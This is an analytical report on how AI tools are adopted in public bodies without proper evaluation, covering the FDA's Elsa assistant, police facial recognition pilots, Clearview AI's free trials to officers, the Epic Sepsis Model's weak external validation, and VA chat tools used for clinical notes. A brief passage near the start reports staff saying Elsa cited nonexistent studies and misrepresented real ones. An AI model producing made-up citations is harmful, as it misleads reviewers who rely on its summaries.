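The agency launched the assistant, called Elsa, on 2 June, four weeks ahead of its deadline. In July CNN reported that employees found it useful for meeting notes and summaries but said it also cited studies that did not exist and misrepresented real ones. Makary replied that he had not heard those particular concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. In December the FDA also offered its staff AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

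Makary used his authority to introduce Elsa, so its launch was not a default conversion either. One could still happen within the agency if reviewers come to depend on Elsa's summaries in drug reviews, since Makary approved it only as an optional assistant.

### Why pilots overstate

People who volunteer for a pilot tend to be keen on the tool and careful with it. Suppose an assistant makes a serious error in 40 of every 1,000 answers. Volunteers who catch nine in ten of these errors miss 4. If the organisation then gives the same software to everyone, and busier colleagues catch only half the errors, they miss 20. The FDA's published evidence came from reviewers in the pilot, and the complaints came after everybody had access. In London the passers-by had not volunteered, but specialist officers watched the screens.

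A pilot also gets more attention than routine use. Carlo told the Essex researchers that no force could routinely surround a van with 20 officers, as she said the Met had done in its trials. With fewer officers nearby, more flagged people would get away, and those watching the screen would have less help judging doubtful matches.

Organisers often start where the tool is most likely to do well. The Met chose Croydon because of its crime rate and because it had used facial recognition there before. By contrast, when the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at some of London's busiest stations, they got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). At Croydon's rate, they would have made about 120 arrests. The watchlists and crowds were presumably different, so results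 from one site are a poor forecast for another.

Short pilots miss rare failures. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer who checks 100 of an assistant's answers and finds no invented study can rule out only an error rate above about 3 per cent. An agency that then asks the assistant thousands of questions could still receive dozens of invented studies. Short pilots also end before people grow used to a tool and stop checking it.

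Without a comparison group, the organisers cannot tell what would have happened without the technology. If crime had also fallen by 8 per cent in similar town centres without cameras, the cameras could account for at most about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's 10.5 per cent fall. To test Elsa, the FDA could have given the same applications to reviewers with and without the assistant, then compared their speed and their mistakes.

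The London trials of 2016 to 2019 are an awkward case for this argument because their results were poor and the Met's later results were much better. The Met was right that the technology had promise, and banning it after the first bad figures would have been a mistake if the later figures are sound. But the trials could hardly have led the Met to stop, because it had not said beforehand what result would count as failure. Fussey and Murray also found no clear markers of success for the policing side. A force could set a simple threshold for failure, for example by agreeing to withdraw the cameras if more than a third of stops are mistakes, or if the cameras produce fewer arrests per officer hour than ordinary patrols. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported that the British Transport Police were still running trials in August 2026, two months after the station figures came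 out.

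## Clearview AI: free trials given to individual police officers

People working for the Metropolitan Police ran more than 150 searches on Clearview AI, a face-search program, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* (2021), which drew on leaked company data. The force announced its trials of live facial recognition but declined to discuss Clearview AI.

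Clearview is a New York company that copies pictures of people, without asking them, from websites such as Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. By 2020 it had about 3 billion images. An officer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, and the software shows similar faces with links to the pages they came from. The search covers almost anyone who has appeared online, whereas the London cameras compared passers-by with a list of wanted people.

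### How the trials avoided procurement

Between summer 2019 and February 2020, almost anyone with a police or government email address could open a Clearview account, usually with unlimited searches for 30 days. In marketing emails that BuzzFeed News obtained through public records requests, the company promised police in Lakeland, Florida, "No strings attached" and a one-minute installation. It told officers to "run wild" and to test the software on friends and family. It encouraged police in Victoria, Australia, to run more than 100 searches during a trial, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Slack and Dropbox had sold office software in much the same way, hoping that employees who liked a free version would press their employers to pay for it.

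An ordinary purchase is slower because several people have to agree to it. The US Army's 1st Special Forces Command bought five Clearview licences in 2025 and renewed them in 2026. Biometric Update's *US Army renews Clearview AI facial recognition contract for special operations* describes records that include a written justification, an accuracy requirement of at least 98 per cent, security standards and an end date. The justification limited competition by calling Clearview the only suitable product, so the Army may not have chosen well, but an auditor could find and question the people who made that judgement.

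Police purchasing rules vary, but the table sets out the usual steps and what happened to each in a typical Clearview trial.

| Step in a purchase | Decision point | In a free trial |
|---|---|---|
| State the need | A commander agrees that the unit needs a tool | An officer responded to an advertisement or a colleague's tip |
| Compare products | A purchasing officer selects one or justifies having no competition | The officer tried the one on offer |
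| Review law and privacy | A responsible official accepts the risks | Nobody had to review anything |
| Approve the cost | A budget holder agrees to pay | There was no cost to approve |
| Sign a contract | An authorised person agrees terms on data, security and audits | The officer accepted Clearview's standard terms |
| Set rules for use | A chief decides who may search, and for what | The officer decided |
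| Renew or stop | A manager looks at the results | The trial ran out, or continued without a review |

Most of these checks begin with a request to spend money. US federal agencies, for example, must assess privacy effects when they procure outside technology that handles personal information, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. A free trial involves no payment, so the staff who would normally ask for that assessment may never hear about it. Clearview's code of conduct required users to have their employer's authorisation, but the company did not make them prove it. After March 2020 it began asking for a superior's approval and an administrator to monitor use, and in 2021 it began requiring users to enter a case number before each search.

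### What the leaked data showed

An unnamed source gave BuzzFeed News data on Clearview searches run between 2018 and February 2020. The data listed 1,803 publicly funded bodies in the United States where more than 7,000 people had run nearly 340,000 searches. Reporters asked all of these bodies whether their staff had used Clearview; 337 confirmed that they had, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer.

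The company neither confirmed nor disputed the data when the reporters asked in March 2021. A year earlier, its lawyer had told BuzzFeed News that there were "numerous inaccuracies in this illegally obtained information". He gave no examples, and his complaint that the information was illegally obtained suggests that it came from Clearview.

The denials are weaker evidence against the data than they look, because another 69 bodies first denied any use and then found some when they checked. If the 210 continuing denials are separate from these, about a quarter of the original denials were wrong. Eric Thunberg, a police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers could not sign up for the software on their own. He later found that a few had done so in 2019 and used it to investigate threats against schools. "Absent of your inquiry, we never would have known about it," he told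 the reporters.

The number of searches is less useful for judging how far police work depended on Clearview. A search could be part of an investigation, a demonstration at a trade show or an officer looking up a colleague as a test. People averaged under 50 searches each, and many probably tried the software and forgot about it. Those trials were not default conversions, because no real decision came to depend on them.

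At a National Guard training centre in Washington state, an instructor signed up without permission and added Clearview to a course for police officers. Police in New York City ran more than 11,000 searches, the most of any body in the data. The department said that its practices had neither authorised nor expressly banned such services. The lack of a ban isn't approval by the test set out at the start, and the officers had little evidence beyond the company's own claims. Officials at 34 bodies told the reporters that they had found staff using Clearview without approval.

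Elsewhere, BuzzFeed News found nearly 14,000 searches by staff at 88 organizations in 24 countries. Some learned of Clearview in October 2019, when outside participants presented the software at a child-protection event at Europol, the EU's police agency. Finnish investigators got the idea there and ran almost 120 searches. Their leaders first denied this, then confirmed it a few weeks later. The Swedish police said they "did not know and had not approved the use" by their staff, and the country's data protection authority fined them about $290,000.

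### What auditors found in Washington and Ottawa

The federal audit is independent of the leak. GAO surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers and found that ten had used Clearview and ten had used some commercial face-recognition service on a free trial. Fourteen agencies had used systems from outside the federal government in criminal investigations, and 13 of those agencies lacked complete, current information about which systems their staff were using. One agency had to ask its field staff, who answered from memory. Another told the auditors that its employees used no such systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

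These outside systems included state driving-licence databases as well as Clearview, so the finding covers more than free trials. The tax authority's criminal investigators said they did not track outside systems because they did not own them. The postal inspectors said the owner was responsible for governing use, which in Clearview's case meant the company selling the system to the police.

The auditors relied on agencies' own reports, which could omit use the agencies didn't know about. The Capitol Police, which guards Congress, reported using no commercial face-recognition system between April 2018 and March 2020, but the leaked data include more than 60 Clearview searches by its staff. The leaked data may be more accurate, because the Capitol Police was one of the 13 agencies that did not track outside systems.

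Canada's national police force, the RCMP, told the federal privacy regulator on 29 January 2020 that it had not used Clearview. The force's privacy staff had asked its technical experts, and none knew of any use. The next month, news broke that someone had stolen Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP, and the force corrected its answer. It had bought two licences in October 2019 and opened 17 trial accounts, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021).

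The RCMP estimated that it had used the software 78 times: 19 to identify victims, 14 to look for a suspect and 45 for tests. Clearview's logs showed 521 searches. The regulator concluded that the RCMP had failed to account for about 85 per cent of them.

That figure treats each "use" as a single search. The RCMP objected that one use could involve several, for example when a specialist searched for the same child at different ages or in different lighting. To explain the whole gap, each use would have to average nearly seven searches. But officers ran only 33 searches from the accounts labelled for victim identification, for 19 reported uses, or fewer than two searches per use, so the RCMP's explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. Although the missing records do not show that officers misused the software, the RCMP cannot rule out misuse without them.

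The logs are also consistent with the leaked data, which included more than 450 RCMP searches up to February 2020. The logs recorded 521 by July, when the force lost access.

No one at the RCMP assessed the privacy risks before opening any of its 19 Clearview accounts, including the two it paid for. In June 2020, eight months after the purchase, the force completed a checklist to decide whether it needed an assessment. The regulator found that the RCMP had broken the law because Clearview had collected the pictures unlawfully. The RCMP replied that the law did not require it to verify a supplier's legal position and that it had reasonably relied on Clearview's word. It still agreed to adopt new controls, and the regulator said checks should cover trial services, among other things.

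The RCMP restricted the software to emergencies in March 2020. It did not stop using the software until July, when Clearview ended its operations in Canada, according to the RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021).

### Who stopped and who bought it

After BuzzFeed News reporters asked about Clearview, five American organisations told them they would pause or ban its use. Los Angeles police banned commercial facial recognition after more than 25 officers had run nearly 475 searches without authorisation. California's justice department blocked Clearview's website. Utah barred state agencies from accepting free trials of facial recognition software.

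Bans did not always stop police from using Clearview, because an officer could still sign up alone. Alameda, California, voted in December 2019 to prohibit facial recognition, but its police continued to use Clearview until at least February 2020. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, paid for the software, then suspended its use when the company would not fully comply with an audit. BuzzFeed News reported that officers there opened free trials after the ban.

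Other agencies turned trials into contracts. A police captain in Senoia, Georgia, moved from a free account to a paid licence. Immigration and Customs Enforcement began a paid pilot in 2019 and signed a $224,000 contract in August 2020.

By early 2020, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had more than 270 Clearview accounts and had run nearly 7,500 searches without a contract. In June 2025 it bought Clearview for two Border Patrol sectors, Spokane and Yuma, for $45,000 in total. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* reported that in February 2026 CBP added a $225,000 contract for 15 licences for its National Targeting Center and Border Patrol intelligence staff. The article could not establish whether CBP had carried out the privacy analysis its department requires. By the time of that contract, Clearview advertised more than 60 billion images. CBP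 uses the software to identify and vet people, but says it takes no enforcement action based solely on Clearview leads, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. The Army's renewal of its Clearview contract could be worth up to $339,415 by 2030, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem*.

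The tax investigators who once said that tracking was not their job improved their controls. From December 2022, a director had to approve each use of facial recognition and keep a record. In May 2024, the investigators told the auditors that they had "no plans" to use outside systems, so the auditors dropped their request for a risk assessment. In March 2026, the investigators bought a $63,000 Clearview subscription, according to Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal*. A director had to approve each use, but the auditors were no longer asking for the risk assessment that should inform those approvals.

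An agency can also start using the software before buying a licence. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the software was running at the BIA, apparently the Bureau of Indian Affairs, months before a notice was issued for the purchase, without competition, of six accounts for missing-person cases.

### The case for trials, and the records they needed

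Police can reasonably argue that a detective can learn more about a tool by trying it on a few old cases than by reading a brochure, and that a free trial lets a small department find out that it does not want a product without paying for it. Some departments did decide against buying Clearview, including the one in Leawood, Kansas, where two officers had run 50 searches. The Australian Federal Police described its seven-week use of Clearview as a limited pilot to judge whether the tool suited child-protection work.

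Some searches also helped. The RCMP said that Clearview contributed to the rescue of two children, and the captain in Senoia identified a man suspected of cashing fake cheques. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (October 2026) reports that an operation on Long Island located 34 missing children and teenagers. It would be wrong to dismiss such cases because the vendor reported them, but a list of solved cases doesn't show how many searches found nothing or produced wrong leads, or which cases officers would have solved anyway. In Tacoma, Washington, an officer ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial and knew of no resulting arrests.

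Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, also pointed out that there had been no reported wrongful arrests. But such arrests were unlikely to be detected, because a defendant who does not know that police used the software cannot blame it for a mistake. In 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a colleague in Florida whether to name Clearview in reports, and the colleague replied that he could just write "through the use of investigative techniques". In Miami, a protester's lawyer learned from a television report that Clearview had played a role in his client's arrest.

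A real evaluation would have started with a written question and a named person responsible for answering it. It would have included photographs of people the testers could already identify, with some photographs as blurry as ordinary CCTV footage. An officer in Fort Wayne, Indiana, said that such images were often too poor for Clearview to be useful. The testers would also have needed to search for people who were not in the database. A source ran more than 30 searches for BuzzFeed News, including several for computer-generated faces, and Clearview matched two of those faces to pictures of real people.

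Clearview advertised 98 per cent accuracy on a benchmark of 1 million faces, a claim no independent body had verified. Even a good result on a million faces is weak evidence of how the software would perform in a search of the whole internet, because false matches increase with the size of the database. If the software wrongly matches a share f of other people's pictures, a search of N pictures produces about fN false matches. If f were one in a billion, a hypothetical and very low rate, a search of a million pictures would almost never produce a false match. A search of 3 billion would produce about 3, and a search of 60 billion about 60, unless the software showed only the closest matches.

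For real cases, officers would have had to log each search with a case number, the faces returned, whether the lead was right and how they had confirmed it. They would also have needed a comparison, which Chicago police already had because they searched their own mugshots first and tried Clearview only if they found no match. Counting the cases they then solved with Clearview would have shown what it added to the mugshot search.

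The Secret Service ran a test of this kind on a different system. It stored photographs of 23 volunteer employees, checked whether cameras around the White House could recognise them, and decided not to adopt the system. According to the leaked data, Secret Service staff also ran about 5,600 searches on Clearview, at a time when the agency had no way to track which outside systems they used.

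## The Epic Sepsis Model: a prediction tool supplied with the hospital record system

The Epic Sepsis Model is part of an electronic health record system, which hospital staff use to write notes, order drugs and read test results. A hospital that uses the model has usually been through a long and costly process to buy the whole record system. The seller, Epic Systems, is an American company that supplied 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems in 2021. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by then, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a large independent test in which it performed poorly.

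### How a score becomes an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and one in three patients who die in hospital has it. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival, but the first signs, such as a fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses. Hospitals also want a warning because federal health bodies judge them on their sepsis rates.

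Epic built the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. It is a logistic regression that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from facts in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, the patient's clinicians get an alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and that Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6.

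The alert only prompts a doctor or nurse to look at the patient. The alert is useful if that person did not already suspect sepsis and if alerts are rare enough that staff still read them.

### Switching on what is already installed

A hospital that chose a more accurate sepsis model from another supplier would need a second contract, a security review, a connection to the patient data and a place on the clinicians' screens. Epic's model already has access to the data and the screens, so the hospital may need only a licence and some configuration. A manager who prefers the outside model has to show that its extra accuracy justifies months of work, and few managers have the figures to do so.

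Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 90 per cent of hospitals using the market-leading record system had predictive AI in 2024, compared with 50 per cent of hospitals using other systems. This may partly be because the leading vendor's customers are larger or better organised. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* adjusts for size, ownership and location, and still finds that hospitals contracting with a leading vendor were 20.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted machine learning, about half the raw gap. Some of this remaining difference may come from hospitals that chose their vendor because they wanted its prediction tools.

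People can also mistake the purchase of the record system for an evaluation of the model. A hospital choosing a record system asks whether it loses orders, bills correctly and stays running, and years of daily use then give staff good reason to trust it for those tasks. That experience teaches them almost nothing about whether one of its models can predict sepsis. The benefits office's licence posed the same problem, since approval to buy the software did not cover every use of it. Even a research hospital can overestimate a bundled model, judging by the title of *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary of the Michigan study from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research.

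### What the Michigan researchers found in 2021

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published the study, an external validation, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They first disagreed with Epic about what the model should predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals bill inconsistently and that clinicians miss cases. He thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital or a patient, though he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

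His team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It applied these criteria to 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 and found sepsis in 2,552. The team then looked at the scores the model had given these patients before sepsis began.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the usual measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers got 0.63.

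At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67 per cent). These rates give roughly the following numbers per 1,000 admissions.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| No alert | 44 | 776 | 820 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff who answered every alert would examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The absence of an alert was even less informative. It gave nurses no good reason to feel reassured, because 5.4 per cent of the 820 patients without an alert had sepsis, hardly below the 6.6 per cent among all patients.

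Results at other hospitals varied but were seldom reassuring. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, which are the hospitals that most need a warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined about 146,000 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023 and found that the alert had no meaningful ability to identify sepsis cases there.

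### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model counts these orders as signs of risk, and its score crosses the threshold at 12:20. At one o'clock, the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A standard evaluation would count this as 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and her orders helped raise the score, a problem researchers call label leakage.

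Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came about in this way. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, before the patient met the definition of sepsis, staff had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. The team then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time counting scores only up to an earlier point in the stay.

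| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered any of these tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 per cent of stays, so by the strictest measure, flagging patients at random would have worked about as well. The 0.87 figure is also correctly calculated, but most of that accuracy comes from predictions made after clinicians had acted.

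The strictest figure may somewhat understate the model's accuracy. For each stay, the researchers used the highest score before the cutoff. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition five hours after admission, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, so many of them had far more chances to receive a high score. Less information was also available early in a stay. To test the effect, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so predicting sepsis before anyone suspects it is hard for any model. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that the model depended more on what clinicians had already done.

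Staff on the ward can be misled in the same way as an evaluator. They see alerts for patients they are already treating who turn out to have sepsis, but no alerts for the patients the model misses, so the model gains a reputation for being right.

### Epic's reply

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports Epic's response to the 2021 study. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher one. It also said each hospital had to tune the model before using it.

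A higher threshold would have reduced the 158 false alerts but raised the number of missed cases above 44, and 6 was within the range Epic recommended. The reply doesn't account for the AUROC of 0.63 either, because that figure describes how the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds. EHRIntelligence reported that another group tried the higher settings and found that they reduced false alarms but missed an unacceptable number of cases and made late detection worse.

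Epic added that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers had written that it found only 7 per cent of sepsis patients whom clinicians missed. Both figures probably describe the same patients, since 183 is 7 per cent of all 2,552 sepsis cases. That is about five patients in every 1,000 admissions, from 180 alerts. Catching five patients early could well justify the work if staff can keep checking the other 175 alerts, but they may not be able to.

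### The second version

In November 2022 Epic released a new version that uses boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules. Each hospital trains it on its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a definition that doctors use. These changes address most of the earlier criticism.

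The best test of the updated model so far is Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 visits to four health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the range fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, the new version was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. The 2021 figures are therefore out of date as evidence against the current product.

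The number of false alerts is still high. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. For 1,000 visits at Michigan, that means about 25 correct alerts, 16 missed cases and 160 false alerts. When each score is counted separately, a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a separate evaluation of the new version, reports an AUROC of 0.86 for whole stays but 0.62 for individual predictions, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Clinicians receive individual predictions, so the lower AUROC is closer to their experience.

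In the first hour, the new version also needs a blood count to give a reliable score. At Michigan, 30 per cent of the patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, and the researchers excluded them. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60 to about 42 per cent. This is a severe way to count, since many of these patients were probably ill enough on arrival for staff to notice.

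A patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition only after clinicians have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a case that nobody treated cannot count as one the model missed. The definition also identifies sepsis late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics, on average, seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. A model that alerts four hours before the patient meets the definition may therefore still alert later than a careful doctor would like.

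### Whether patients do better

A model can rank patients well and still change nothing if staff ignore it or would have acted anyway. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2024), Epic said that hospitals had published evidence of benefits from the first version, including a 44 per cent reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. These would be large gains, and they are compatible with a low AUROC, because hospitals that introduce an alert often train staff and set up a response team at the same time, and the improvement could come mainly from the team. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

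A trial can isolate the alert's effect by randomly assigning which patients staff see it for. Yasir Tarabichi, who worked on the 2026 validation, had earlier led such a trial in an emergency department. It used sepsis warnings to get antibiotics to patients sooner. The 2026 validation did not measure whether fewer patients died.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, came into use with more of this evidence. Its developers published an early version of the score in a scientific journal in 2015. In 2022 they and their colleagues published a prospective study of patients' outcomes at several sites as the system went into use, and another on why clinicians adopted it and whether it changed the timing of treatment. In a prospective study, researchers can record who saw an alert, what they did next and what happened to the patient. The 2021 Michigan researchers could not learn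 any of this from old scores. A prospective study is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because patients whose doctors respond quickly may differ from the rest.

According to Wong and colleagues, even Epic's new version is generally less accurate than TREWS and two other leading research models, although the figures come from different hospitals. The new version was nevertheless running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

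### Who tests the models

A hospital can check a sepsis model against records it already holds. Paige Nong and colleagues examined how many hospitals do so in *Health Affairs* in 2025, using a survey that 2,425 US hospitals had answered in 2023. About 65 per cent used predictive models (University of Minnesota School of Public Health). Among the hospitals that used them, 79 per cent got models from their record vendor (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*), but only 61 per cent had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent for bias (Healthcare Dive). These figures suggest that about one US hospital in four was using models whose accuracy it had not checked locally.

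Hospitals that built their own models tested them more often than hospitals that used their vendor's. Richer hospitals and those in large groups also tested more often. Nong's team suggested several reasons for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical staff and a belief that nobody required it. A small hospital with no data scientists is therefore likely to depend on its vendor to supply the model and to confirm that it works.

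Testing has since become more common. In the 2024 survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 71 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI said they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63 per cent a year earlier. Another 11 per cent said they had evaluated a few, and 15 per cent did not know whether anyone had evaluated them. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's computer systems, so others at those hospitals were probably no better informed. Two-thirds of the hospitals named a committee or task force responsible for evaluation. All these figures are self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals invited replied.

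Results from the four health systems in the 2026 study show what a hospital risks by skipping the test. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory, in Georgia, at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients, and the software would not have shown an error message.

A test of a model also goes out of date. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each hospital group's first Covid-19 case. The daily share of patients who set off alerts from the first version of Epic's model rose from 9 to 21 per cent, and total alerts rose by 43 per cent even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Nurses notice excess alerts immediately,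 but it took a research project to find that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

Michigan's committee had chosen a threshold, so the hospital's use of the model was a decision, though one based on much weaker evidence than its own researchers later produced. The hospital kept using the first version for its alerts until it switched to the second in late 2024, more than three years after the first study. It may have kept the first version because it had no better tool ready and even a poor alert identifies a few patients. When Wong and colleagues compared the two versions, they would ideally have run both silently, so that alerts could not influence what clinicians ordered. They could not do this at any of the four health systems because the hospitals depended on the models for patient care.

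## Chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs: general software used for clinical work

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose health service treats former members of the armed forces, gave its staff two general chat tools and authorised staff to enter patients' health information. Such a tool will draft a letter, explain a spreadsheet or write up a patient's visit, depending on what the user types. A hospital can check how well a sepsis model works because the model has a single purpose, but it can test a chat tool for a particular task only after someone has specified that task.

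VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) began reviewing the chat tools in October 2025, issued a short warning in January 2026 and published its findings in June. According to its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), clinicians were drafting medical notes with the tools, while VA applied much stricter safeguards to another product that did similar work.

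### From the chat box to the medical record

VA built one of the tools, VA GPT, and Microsoft makes the other, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. To draft a note, a doctor pastes in clinical information, such as the transcript of a visit, and adds a prompt, an instruction about what to write. She can then copy the draft into the patient's electronic record. In January, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that clinicians could also use the output to support medical decisions, and that errors or omissions in it might affect diagnosis and treatment.

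Staff needed almost no money, permission or effort to start using VA GPT. According to MeriTalk, VA's AI inventory describes it as a chat tool on the department's own network, open to all employees. In its AI strategy, VA (2025) made wider staff access its first priority and reported that a pilot of VA GPT saved each user about 10 hours a month at a cost of $1.25. That is roughly 12 cents per hour saved, which gave budget holders little reason to object. Like the FDA's early claims for Elsa, the reported time savings are evidence only about speed.

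VA's AI leaders knew about the clinical use of the chat tools and supported it, whereas police chiefs often did not know that their officers were using Clearview. The AI leaders' teams gave regular online presentations on generative AI in health care, wrote prompting tips, and drafted instructions for writing clinical notes with VA GPT. Yet one of these leaders told the inspectors that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions". The department's guidance on appropriate clinical use of VA GPT was still a draft.

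### Nobody could count the clinical users

The inspectors found no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. As a rough sign of interest, they looked at two discussion sites on Microsoft Teams. Over 90 days between October 2025 and January 2026, a site for feedback on VA GPT had 10,997 active users and a more general AI site had 4,835. These users could have been doctors or non-clinical staff, such as programmers and accountants. Staff wrote only 1,303 posts and replies on the VA GPT site, fewer than one for every eight active users, so most users probably just read it.

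Some outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) notes that the number does not appear in the inspectors' report and suggests that reporters may have added the two sites' user counts together. That would count anyone active on both sites twice. Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) reports that more than 50,000 VA staff use commercial AI products. These include Copilot Chat but also programs for checking grammar, transcribing meetings and writing software, so that figure does not measure clinical use either.

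Two employees had built an app for colleagues to share prompts, which gave better evidence of what staff were doing. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising care and 6 for other purposes.

Clinical prompts made up 59 per cent of those shared, but the clinical share of all use could be much higher or lower. A prompt that one nurse uploaded and never used again counts the same as one that a whole clinic uses every day. People are also more likely to share prompts for repetitive work, and medical notes are repetitive. The app, which was on a site run by the chief AI officer's team, is good evidence that some staff used the chat tools for notes, but it doesn't show how many clinicians did.

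### Why the Scribe counted as high-impact

VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. VA classed it as high-impact, a category defined in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21), which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to federal agencies in April 2025.

Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, access to important services, or health and safety, among other things. OMB also lists uses, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, that it presumes to be high-impact when they meet the "principal basis" condition. An official who decides that a listed use does not meet the definition must notify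 the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

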